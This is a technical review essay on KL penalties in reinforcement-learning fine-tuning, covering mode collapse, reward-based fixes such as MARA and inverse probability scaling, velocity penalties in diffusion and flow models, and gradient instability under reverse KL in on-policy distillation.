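Good outputs get a larger bonus the rarer they are under the reference model. Substituting r' into the formula for the tilted target gives p_ref(y) exp(r'(y)/beta) = p_ref(z) exp(r(z)/beta), which is the same for every good output. The new target is therefore uniform over outputs above the threshold, while outputs below it keep their original weights relative to one another.

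In the two-mode example, a threshold of 0.75 makes the first mode the anchor. At beta = 0.15, MARA raises the second mode's reward from 1 to 1.035, because the original target gave more probability to the first mode. At beta = 0.1, it lowers the second mode's reward from 1 to 0.94, because the original target gave more probability to the second.

A uniform distribution over good outputs is not always desirable for text. A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept any amount of irrelevant text before it, and rambling correct answers vastly outnumber sensible ones. The exact MARA target would therefore consist mostly of text that the reference model would almost never write. A policy that starts from the reference model rarely samples such text, so a short run probably avoids the problem, but then MARA works partly because training stops before the optimum. The bonuses can also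 be large, since a correct answer whose log-probability is 100 nats below the anchor's gains an extra reward of 1 at beta = 0.01.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model preferred. With MARA, many runs learned both to use the correct format and to give the two answers about equally often. This held for both reverse and forward KL penalties.

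They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and tested it on creative questions, with ten responses to each. RLOO, one of the baselines, resembles GRPO but compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The held-out reward comes from a second reward model.

| Training | Held-out reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses out of ten |
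|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the held-out reward and the variety of word sequences, but not the variety of meaning, measured by the distance between embeddings of the responses. All the trained models scored below the reference model on variety of meaning, and MARA with reverse KL scored lowest. MARA's gain in distinct responses with reverse KL could be noise, because the counts have standard errors of about 0.25. GRPO had barely reduced this count, so there was little collapse for MARA to correct.

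The third test used models that generate molecules as strings of characters. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard algorithm for this task, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. Across two reward functions and two reward thresholds, MARA found more unique high-reward molecules in all four cases (6,834 compared with 6,569 in one case) and reached the first hundred sooner. The number of structurally distinct groups, a broader measure of variety, was almost equal in three cases and lower with MARA in the case above, at 59 compared with 67.

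Some of MARA's gain may come from the choice of settings. With a different weight on the reward, REINVENT alone found 1,488 molecules in the hardest case, more than the 1,404 that MARA found at its best setting. GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, "exactly as the theory predicts". The 1-or-2 task supports this claim much better than the other two tasks.

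### Expected reward as the cause

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on expected reward itself. They consider a policy with one softmax score for each outcome and no KL penalty. Gradient ascent changes each score at the rate p_i a_i, where a_i is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. The log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so

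d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If two correct answers earn the same reward, a_i equals a_j, and the more common answer gains faster. D'Aliberti and colleagues describe this feedback loop. Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 30% and 20% on two correct answers and 50% on a wrong one. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones have 82% and 17%. When it has fallen to 0.01%, they have 97% and 2.5%. The tilted target would keep the two correct answers at a ratio of three to two for any beta.

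Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm, which is too strong. Natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for its effect on the distribution, changes the log-ratio at the rate r_i − r_j, so equal rewards leave the ratio alone. (Their abstract in fact gives this second rule, while their theorem gives the first.)

On their account, a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure towards collapse, and trainers must tune it carefully. The penalty is enough to make the tilted target the optimum if gradients are exact and the policy can represent any distribution. But when beta is small and batches are finite, the less common answer may vanish from the samples before the penalty has much effect.

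Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of all outcomes' rewards. This rate is zero when p_i = r_i/R, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In practice, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the group. If six of eight outputs answer 1 and two answer 2, and every output has a reward of 1, the scaled reward is 1.33 for each output that answers 1 and 4 for each that answers 2, so both answers receive the same total.

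This method requires a program that can tell when two outputs have the same outcome, whereas MARA needs only reference probabilities. It cannot raise the probability of an outcome that is missing from the group. It also makes an outcome with half the highest reward half as probable as the best one, which may be too high a probability when quality matters.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent moves and then stops to collect a reward. In two dimensions, the grid had four modes with equal rewards. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

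### Optima and real training runs

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula describes where training would end if it fully optimised the objective, but a real run may end elsewhere. They write in their published abstract that the objective induces collapse regardless of the optimisation algorithm. This is true when the target is concentrated, because a better optimiser would only match that target more closely. But a policy will not necessarily keep every mode that its target contains.

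In Dymetman's toy model, the policy trained with a weak penalty ended at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, which is the reference model without its wrong answers. Another policy of the same restricted form achieved 0.37. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The choice of divergence matters here because it determines which imperfect policy counts as best.

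Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in the published version of their forward KL paper that the field has neglected the choice of divergence, and their comparison of α-divergences fits this view.

Results on GX-Chen and colleagues' own 1-or-2 task suggest that the training process itself affects which answer survives. The two answers earn equal rewards, so the odds between them under the target are the same in every run, whatever the random seed or beta. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but apparently not all did, and runs that end on different answers cannot all have reached the same target. MARA may have helped partly because an even split keeps both answers common in the batches, so chance fluctuations are less likely to eliminate one.

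The target-based explanation is strongest where rewards differ and the penalty is weak, as with learned preference rewards for text or images. In these cases, a tiny difference in score can remove a mode from the optimum itself, and a larger network or better optimiser would not bring it back. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's variety among them, so any loss of variety must come from training.

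## What the penalty constrains in diffusion and flow models

The tilted target is a distribution over finished images, but most image fine-tuning methods apply their penalty to the steps that produce an image. A diffusion model starts from random noise x_T and removes it in T steps to reach the image x_0. Each step has a simple probability. However, countless sequences of intermediate images can lead to the same x_0, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

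p(x_0) = ∫ p(x_T) p(x_{T−1} | x_T) ... p(x_0 | x_1) dx_1 ... dx_T.

Each intermediate image consists of tens of thousands of numbers, so nobody can compute this integral exactly during training. A language model doesn't have this problem because it can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way, by generating them in order.

Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 remove noise by following a velocity field v(x_t, t), which gives the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change. In pretraining, the network receives a mix of an image x_0 and noise ε, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict ε − x_0. To generate an image, a sampler can follow the field exactly or add a little fresh noise at each step. Only a sampler that adds noise gives each step a usable probability.

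### From Gaussian steps to a velocity penalty

When the sampler adds fresh noise, it draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean a_t x_t + b_t v(x_t, t) and variance σ_t². The sampler fixes a_t, b_t and σ_t, so the policy and the reference model share them, and their means differ by b_t (v − v_ref). By the formula already used for the consistency model, the KL for one step from x_t is

b_t² / (2σ_t²) × ||v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)||².

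A whole path has a probability equal to that of its starting noise times those of its steps. Both models start from the same noise distribution, which cancels in the ratio, so the log-ratio for the path is a sum over steps. Averaging over the policy's paths gives

KL(paths) = sum over t of E[ b_t² / (2σ_t²) × ||v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)||² ].

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, report that most methods use a squared velocity difference of this kind as their reverse KL penalty, often with simpler weights. If the sampler adds no noise, σ_t is zero and the path KL is infinite whenever the velocities differ. The plain squared difference still works as a penalty then, but it is no longer a KL divergence between paths.

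### Same images, different paths

A path includes the finished image, so its KL also splits into a part for the image and a part for the route to it:

KL(paths) = KL(p || p_ref) + E_{x_0 ~ p}[ KL(earlier steps given x_0) ].

The path KL is the reverse KL between finished images plus a term for the route taken to reach them. The route term is never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the reverse KL between finished images. A policy with a small path KL must therefore produce images in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. A policy with a large path KL may also do so, if it differs from the reference model mainly in its routes.

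In a simple one-step example, each "image" is a single number. The reference model multiplies the starting noise, a standard Gaussian, by 0.8 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its outputs have variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A policy that multiplies by −0.8 instead has exactly the same output distribution, so the KL between images is zero. But for a given starting noise, the two means differ by 1.6 times that noise, and the path KL is 2.56/0.72, or 3.56 nats. This policy drops no modes, yet its path KL is 34 times the reverse KL from dropping a mode with 10% of the probability.

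The reward depends only on the finished image, x_0, so changing the steps that lead to a given image cannot increase it. Passaro and colleagues show that the optimal process keeps the reference model's distribution over earlier steps given x_0. The extra part of the penalty is then zero, and the tilted target remains the optimum. This result assumes that the process can also change the distribution of its starting noise, which a real policy cannot do.

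Suppose that the reward in the example is the number itself and beta is 1, so the tilted target is a Gaussian with mean 1. With the starting noise fixed, the best policy shifts its mean by only 0.36, because the penalty for a shift of m is m²/0.72 when computed along the path and m²/2 when computed between finished images. The path penalty acts like an image penalty 2.8 times as strong. Samplers that add enough noise to make the image independent of the starting noise remove the discrepancy. With other samplers, the policy stays too close to the reference model, which should preserve the reference model's modes.

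Faster methods do not follow the sampling path at all. They take a finished image from the policy, add noise to it, and compare the two velocities there. If the policy's velocity field is the correct one for its own images, one particular weighting makes this comparison equal to the reverse KL between images:

KL(p || p_ref) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ((1 − t)/t) E||v − v_ref||² dt.

(This is the earlier identity for squared score differences, rewritten with velocities.)

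The exact reverse KL has a weight of 9 at t = 0.1 and 0.11 at t = 0.9, so it emphasises the clean end. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights all noise levels equally. RAM, the fine-tuning method on which Passaro and colleagues build, has weights of 0.2 and 1.8 at those two levels, so it emphasises the noisy end. The penalty that these papers call reverse KL is therefore only loosely the reverse KL between images.

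### Diversity at different penalty strengths

If the penalty made the policy drop modes, a stronger penalty should reduce variety. Passaro and colleagues varied beta while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, using GenEval and text rendering (OCR) as rewards. To compare models at equal reward, they took the first checkpoint at which each of three runs reached a threshold, and generated 64 images per prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between images from the same prompt, using DreamSim, a metric trained on human judgements of similarity. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the policy's images and the reference model's.

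| Reward reached | beta | Training steps | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 157 | 132.9 | 0.163 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 2 | 143 | 117.0 | 0.170 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 3 | 187 | 113.2 | 0.184 |
| OCR 0.96 | 2 | 67 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| OCR 0.96 | 4 | 123 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| OCR 0.96 | 5 | 137 | 136.8 | 0.192 |

On both tasks, diversity rose with every increase in beta. The step from 1 to 2 on GenEval is well within the variation between runs, but the overall direction is clear, and the equal rewards rule out the explanation that the strongly penalised models had simply learned less. The penalty still left a large loss. The reference model's diversity is 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the OCR prompts, so the best settings in the table lost 39% and 26% of it. Raising beta further did not help, because at 4 on GenEval and 6 on OCR at least one run never reached the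 threshold. (These values look large only because RAM also multiplies the normalised reward by 100.)

He and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small test. They trained a three-layer diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians, then fine-tuned it on a reward with several high-scoring clusters. The reward failed to rise when beta was large, and the samples collapsed onto a few clusters when it was small.

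Their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are consistent with this. After 2,000 steps of GRPO on GenEval, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.94 and had a diversity of 15.9 on their scale, compared with 21.8 for the reference model. With beta = 0.01, diversity was 21.7, but the score was only 0.81. The penalized model may be more diverse partly because it learned less.

A second algorithm, DiffusionNFT, allows a closer comparison. Without the penalty, it reached 0.94 in 400 steps with a diversity of 11.8. With beta = 0.04, it needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, with a diversity of 13.7. The penalty still preserved some diversity, though much less than in the GRPO experiment.

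He and colleagues blame lost diversity partly on the "intrinsically mode-seeking nature of reinforcement learning". But in their tables, diversity was lowest in the runs without a reverse KL penalty. If mode seeking is reducing diversity in these experiments, the penalty is limiting that effect.

### Instability with weak and strong penalties

Passaro and colleagues also found stability problems at both ends of the beta range. On GenEval with beta = 1, drift varied 3 to 10 times as much between runs as it did at beta = 2 or 3. The reward sometimes fell as much as 0.037 below its previous best but always recovered. With beta = 4, every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and one collapsed.

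On OCR, Passaro and colleagues plotted one run for each setting. The run with beta = 1 collapsed after its peak, while those with beta = 8 and 12 levelled off at 0.950 and 0.923. A strong penalty thus destabilised training on GenEval but only slowed it on OCR. They do not explain the difference. A larger beta may make the penalty's gradient too large for the step size, but then the OCR run with beta = 12 should have been less stable than the GenEval runs with beta = 4.

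The weak-penalty runs on GenEval also show that a model can lose diversity without training failing. With beta = 1, diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps, while the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12. From step 60 on, diversity stayed between 0.155 and 0.168, roughly half its starting value. None of the weak-penalty runs collapsed.

Passaro and colleagues criticise the velocity penalty for constraining the sampling process instead of the images, but they keep it in their own method "for training stability and to limit drift". This casts some doubt on the claim that reverse KL causes unstable training, since even critics of the penalty use it to stabilise training. However, their evidence that it improves stability is limited, because they report no RAM run without the velocity penalty, only runs in which it was weak.

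### Adding a penalty on the images themselves

Passaro and colleagues' DFR (distributional functional rewards) keeps the velocity penalty and adds a measure of how the policy's images are distributed. The derivative of that measure gives each image a bonus, which the algorithm adds to that image's normalised reward. The method needs neither the probability of an image nor a gradient through the measure.

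One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. Its bonus for an image is

average distance to the policy's other images − average distance to the reference model's images.

The policy generates 24 images per prompt, and the reference model supplies eight. Each distance is measured between the model's own compressed representations of two images, then raised to the power 1.75.

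Suppose the reference model has two modes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, images within a mode are identical, and the distance between images in different modes, raised to this power, is D. If the policy gives the smaller mode a probability of s, images in that mode get a bonus 2(0.1 − s)D higher than images in the larger mode. This difference is positive when the smaller mode is too rare and zero when its proportion is correct. Like any other reward, the bonus cannot bring back a mode that no longer appears in the samples.

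A second version penalises differences measured by the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. A third rewards DreamSim diversity alone, so it pushes the policy's images apart without pulling them towards the reference model. The table compares all three with the best RAM setting that reached the same reward.

| Training | GenEval 0.96: drift | GenEval 0.96: diversity | OCR 0.96: drift | OCR 0.96: diversity |
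|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The headline 29% gain in diversity comes from the DreamSim version on GenEval. That version is trained on one form of the DreamSim measure and scored with another, so we should expect it to have some advantage. The largest reduction in drift, 12% when measured with a second image encoder, comes from the Fréchet version on OCR. MMD is the fairest test because it uses no encoder related to the scores. It raised diversity by 13% and reduced drift by 8% on GenEval, and raised diversity by 3% and reduced drift by 9% on OCR. The additions lengthened each training step by 3% to 9%.

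These versions improve on what adjusting beta could achieve, at least on GenEval, where no other setting of RAM reached 0.96 in every run. The results support the complaint that the velocity penalty preserves variety only indirectly. They do not test whether the penalty's direction is at fault, because every version keeps the same penalty. All of the versions also remain well below the reference model's diversity on GenEval.

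### Penalising some images more than others

He et al. argue that only images with misleading rewards need a penalty. Their method, GARDO, ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. If an image ranks much higher on the training reward than on the other two, its training reward is probably misleading. GARDO initially applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the largest gaps, then adjusts the percentage during training.

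GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeds a threshold, and at least once every 100 steps. For images with above-average rewards, it multiplies the learning signal by the distance to the most similar image in the group, so good images that differ more from the others count for more.

On GenEval, the complete method scored 0.95 after 2,000 steps and had a diversity of 25.0, higher than the reference model's 21.8. Without the multiplication by distance, the score was the same but diversity was 20.0. The selective penalty and the resets therefore accounted for the increase from 15.9 to 20.0, and rewarding unusual images accounted for the rest. In the small Gaussian test, that reward was enough to recover every high-scoring cluster, including one whose density under the reference model was a tenth that of the others.

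GARDO also did better on a task beyond its training data. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and tested them on ten. Accuracy was 9% with GRPO at beta = 0.04, 27% at 0.01, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. The stronger penalty limited the new ability, as expected when the reference model almost never draws ten objects correctly, but removing the weaker penalty raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

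Other methods vary the penalty continuously with the reward, but in opposite directions. In *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models that generate crystal structures. They multiply the path KL by λ − r, where r is the reward and λ is slightly above its highest possible value, so the penalty almost disappears for the highest-reward crystals. Zhu and colleagues multiply theirs by the reward, so it is strongest for the highest-reward images, whose scores may come from reward exploitation.

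The difference may reflect how far each group trusts its reward. Chen and colleagues first discard crystals that are unstable, repeated or already known, so a high-scoring sample has passed several independent checks. They encourage variety by reducing the reward for chemical compositions that the model has already produced several times, rather than relying on the KL penalty. In their tests, lowering the reward this way increased the diversity of compositions during training.

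### Poor references and moving references

A strong penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its faults. Zhu and colleagues point out that this matters for the many recent methods that save time by training and sampling the policy without classifier-free guidance. If the reference also runs without guidance, it produces much worse images than it does in ordinary use. The penalty then pulls the policy towards those poor images, against the reward.

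Their solution is to compare the policy's velocity with that of the guided reference model, at a guidance strength of 4.5. Without a reward, this penalty would teach the policy to imitate guidance. With the reward included, the model scored 0.93 on GenEval, and its aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.39 to 5.44. On OCR, it scored 0.92 and kept the reference model's ImageReward score of 0.87, whereas DiffusionNFT scored 0.97 with an ImageReward of −0.81.

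The methods differ in several other ways, and Zhu and colleagues give no figures that isolate the effect of the guided reference. They also report no diversity scores, which matters because guidance reduces variety. Still, the argument follows from the tilted target. As beta grows, the target approaches the reference distribution, so if the reference is bad, even a policy that matches the target perfectly will be bad.

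A reference that moves with the policy creates a different problem. Suppose that training reaches the tilted target, the trainer makes that policy the new reference, and training starts again. Zhu and colleagues show that after K rounds the distribution is proportional to

p_ref(x) exp(K r(x)/beta),

where p_ref is the original reference model. Ten rounds at beta = 1 therefore have the same result as one round at beta = 0.1. In the earlier example with three outputs, that would reduce output A from 39% to 0.02%, although each round seemed to have a strong penalty.

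Zhu and colleagues update the moving reference gradually and keep a second penalty towards the original model. When they updated the moving reference quickly on the OCR task, the reward rose faster, but the KL from the original model became highly unstable and the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds. They also warn that their method can become unstable if the moving reference is too close to the policy, because the log-ratio between the two models, from which the method learns, shrinks towards zero. Slower updates reduced the instability without changing the direction of the KL.

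GARDO's resets avoid the vanishing log-ratio because GARDO uses the reference only for the penalty and learns from the reward directly. The tilt can still accumulate across resets. A run of 2,000 steps has about 20 resets or more, and if every round reached its optimum, 20 rounds at beta = 0.04 would be equivalent to one round at beta = 0.002. Real rounds are too short to reach the optimum, but GARDO has no penalty towards the original model to limit the total change, which may be one reason it needs a separate reward for diversity.

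## Large gradients where the reference gives almost no probability

Most of the failed runs described so far had causes unrelated to the direction of the KL, such as a weak penalty or a loose limit on updates. But reverse KL could also make training unstable by itself. If the policy often produces something that the reference model almost never would, the gradient of reverse KL can become very large, while the gradient of forward KL cannot.

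### Deriving the two gradients

The formulas given earlier for the two gradients follow from the softmax, which turns a language model's score for each token, called a logit and written z_i, into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum over j of exp(z_j).

Raising z_i makes token i more probable and every other token less probable, at the rates

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i (1 − p_i), and ∂p_j/∂z_i = −p_i p_j for any other token j.

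Forward KL depends on the policy only through −sum of p_ref,j log p_j. When z_i rises, log p_i changes at the rate 1 − p_i and the logarithm of every other probability changes at the rate −p_i. The gradient is therefore

−p_ref,i (1 − p_i) + (1 − p_ref,i) p_i = p_i − p_ref,i.

For reverse KL, let L_j stand for the log-ratio log(p_j / p_ref,j). The derivative of p_j L_j with respect to p_j is L_j + 1, so the gradient is

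p_i (L_i + 1) − p_i × sum over j of p_j (L_j + 1) = p_i [L_i − KL(p || p_ref)].

The last step works because the policy's average of L_j is the KL divergence itself.

The forward gradient is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The reverse gradient contains a log-ratio, which has no upper limit. If there are only two tokens, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives the second a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL is 6.21 nats.

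| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Reverse KL gradient | Forward KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.999999 | −0.69 | −3.45 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 13.12 | 3.45 | 0.5 |

Both gradients lower the second token's score, but the reverse one is about seven times as large. If the reference gives the second token a probability of δ, the reverse gradient's size is ¼ log((1 − δ)/δ), which grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. It is 1.73 when δ is one in a thousand and 6.91 when δ is one in a trillion. δ would have to be about 10^−174 for the gradient to reach 100.

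The reverse gradient is large only if the policy also gives the token substantial probability. If the policy produces the second token once in 1,000 attempts instead of half the time, the gradient falls from 3.45 to 0.007. The exact reverse KL gradient on a softmax model can therefore be several times larger than the forward KL gradient, but it would explode only if the reference model were extremely confident.

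### References with too little variance

A Gaussian makes such extreme confidence much easier to reach. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied simulated robots whose policies choose continuous actions, such as the forces on their joints. The penalty was a reverse KL towards a reference model that had learned to imitate an expert.

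For a Gaussian reference with mean μ_0 and variance σ_0², the gradient of the log-density at action a is

−(a − μ_0) / σ_0².

This enters the gradient of the policy's loss directly. For an action 0.5 away from the reference's mean, its size is 50 when the variance is 0.01 and 500 when the variance is 0.001, so it grows in proportion to 1/σ_0². This is consistent with the logarithmic growth above because a Gaussian's density falls off so quickly. The density at that action is about 270,000 times lower than at the mean when the variance is 0.01, and about 10^54 times lower when the variance is 0.001.

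To test the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions at those of a policy with 60% of the best possible performance, and set the reference's variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL and the gradients grew very large, and returns either collapsed or improved less. At even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer's number format.

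Such small variances also arise in ordinary training. A reference network trained on a few demonstrations fits the expert's actions closely, but nothing in its training makes it uncertain in situations the expert never encountered. Rudner and colleagues found that the network's variance collapsed towards zero in those situations. The penalty therefore pulled the policy hardest towards the reference's actions where those actions were worst.

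Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to open a door, and the references compared had the same mean actions but different variances. With variances from neural networks, all kept above about 0.01, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, the success rate was nearly 100%. The penalty was reverse KL in every case, so reverse KL caused the failure only when combined with a reference that had low variance where its mean actions were wrong.

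Diffusion and flow models with Gaussian steps are less exposed to this problem because the sampler fixes the variance of each step, so training cannot make it collapse. Steps with little added noise can still have large gradients, but the policy and the reference have the same variance, so switching to forward KL would make no difference. When the two variances differ, as they can in robot policies, forward KL divides the gap between the means by the policy's variance instead of the reference's, which prevents exploding gradients only if the policy's variance does not also become small.

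### What distillation shows about stability

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on text it generates itself and the teacher takes the place of the reference model. There is often no separate reward, so the divergence is the whole objective, and the student usually starts out quite different from the teacher.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ask how much the average update changes when the texts used for training change slightly. Under forward KL, the change is at most a constant times the distance between the two distributions of texts. The constant depends on how strongly the student's parameters affect its logits, but not on the probabilities either model gives to tokens. They prove that no such constant exists for reverse KL.

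Their proof uses two texts, each two tokens long. The student and teacher agree everywhere except at the second position of the second text, where the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives one of them a probability of δ. One source always supplies the first text, and another supplies the second text a fraction ε of the time. The distance between the sources is ε, but the difference between their average updates is

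ε × (√2/8) × log((1 − δ)/δ),

which grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^−6, the difference is 0.024, about seven times what forward KL would give in the same example. The difference would reach 1 only if δ fell to about 10^−246. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that large changes are common. Piskorz and colleagues note that it does not prove that reverse KL must be unstable in any particular run. They also show that reverse KL has a similar guarantee if the log-ratios at each position stay within a fixed range.

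Their experiments do show a practical difference. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic game called Countdown. Accuracy averaged over the three tasks was between 71% and 73% under forward KL for every combination of text source and learning rate, but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL. Reverse KL also produced larger and more variable gradient norms on Countdown, with sharp spikes early in training.

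These runs clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1. When Piskorz and colleagues removed the clipping, accuracy fell substantially under reverse KL, while forward KL still worked at higher learning rates. This is good evidence that large gradients can harm reverse KL training and that clipping them helps.

A possible explanation is how Adam, the optimiser they used, responds to a spike in the gradient. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Early in training, this is close to a plain average of all the squares so far. If the tenth gradient is ten times as large as each of the nine before it, the average rises to 10.9 times its usual value, and an ordinary update shrinks to about 30% of its usual size. Forty steps later, updates would still be only about 58% of their usual size. One bad step can therefore move the student in the wrong direction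 and then slow its recovery. When the student writes its own training texts, that step also makes the next texts worse.

Reverse KL performed much better when the model trained on its own samples at a low learning rate, which is the setting closest to reward fine-tuning. There it reached 69.3% accuracy on the medical questions, compared with 67.0% for forward KL. When the model trained on texts from the teacher at the same learning rate, reverse KL reached only 5.7%, although results varied widely between random seeds.

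### Bounded gradients do not guarantee better results

*MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where extreme disagreement is especially likely. Two teachers debate each problem, then assign probabilities to the student's tokens with the debate transcript in their context. The student generates without the transcript, so it may choose a token that the teachers now give almost no probability. Under reverse KL, the training loss swung across two orders of magnitude on tasks that require many steps with software tools, but fell smoothly on code.

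The paper compares three divergences on a student model with 4 billion parameters. The second column gives the limit the paper proves for the gradient on any one logit.

| Divergence | Limit on gradient | Tool tasks, average score | Code tasks, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | – | 18.7 | 41.5 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 21.7 | 40.7 |
| Reverse KL | None | 22.2 | 48.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 | 25.7 | 44.7 |

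Jensen–Shannon's clear lead on the tool tasks fits the gradient explanation. Forward KL's results do not, since it has the tightest limit on gradients but scored lowest of the three divergences on both kinds of task. Reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL on the tool tasks despite its swings in loss. However, Wang and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, which would hide a collapse late in training.

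In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more severe failures. They varied the divergence gradually from reverse to forward KL, and applied it wherever the teacher gave the student's token no more probability than the student did. The gradient norm had its worst spikes at and near reverse KL, and was smoothest at and near forward KL. Under reverse KL, the student's entropy rose sharply and then collapsed almost to zero, and its reasoning deteriorated badly. They suspect the student settled into a narrow way of writing that kept the reverse KL low without learning to reason like the teacher.

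Near-zero teacher probabilities may not explain this collapse, because Jia and colleagues computed the divergence only over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens. This leaves out most tokens with extreme log-ratios, although the 32nd token can still have a tiny probability when the teacher is very confident. The divergence also did not penalise tokens outside the list, which may be why entropy rose at first.

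The ordinary form of on-policy distillation, which uses each sampled token's log-ratio as a reward, depended heavily on the student's earlier training in tests by Jia and colleagues. After 3,000 steps of training on worked examples, distillation raised the score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 45.9% to 49.3% on competition mathematics. After only 1,000 steps, distillation lowered it from 36.5% to 34.8%. Jia and colleagues explain this by tokens that the student needs but almost never produces. Penalising a bad token raises the scores of other tokens only in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so the gradient on a needed token is too small and its score barely rises. They attribute a separate problem, noisy updates, to a long tail of tokens to which the teacher gave much lower probabilities than the student did. They say that the log-ratio grows exponentially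 as a probability approaches zero, but it grows logarithmically.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports a different kind of instability, which occurs when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy experiment with 80 tokens, each step sampled a token from the student's ten most probable and adjusted that token's score in proportion to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The student's most probable token changed 7.3 times on average with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one.

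The experiment's design may account for much of this. The student's ten probabilities always add up to one, but even the uncertain teacher's ten most likely tokens hold only about half of its probability. The average adjustment is therefore negative, and the scores of the top ten keep falling until other tokens replace them. This effect is much weaker with the confident teacher, whose ten most likely tokens hold about 95% of the probability. The unbounded log-ratio is not the cause, because the uncertain teacher gives no token a probability near zero. In the same paper's tests on a real language model, reverse KL had higher average accuracy than forward KL on three of four mathematics benchmarks.

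### Why large gradients and lost modes are different problems

Mode dropping and large gradients can each occur without the other, but both come from the heavy penalty that reverse KL puts on outputs that are improbable under the reference model. If a restricted policy cannot cover two modes without also producing improbable outputs between them, the penalty can make it drop one. The penalty can also produce a large gradient when the policy is already producing improbable outputs.

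In the two-token example, the large gradient lowers the policy's probability for a token that has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. That token is not a mode of the reference model, and removing it brings the policy closer to the reference. A policy could keep every mode of the reference model and still have large gradients because it also produces such tokens.

By contrast, a policy that has lost a mode may have almost no gradient, because the reverse KL gradient shrinks with the policy's probability on that mode. Such a run would not look unstable. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that the small gradient slows learning but does not change the optimum.

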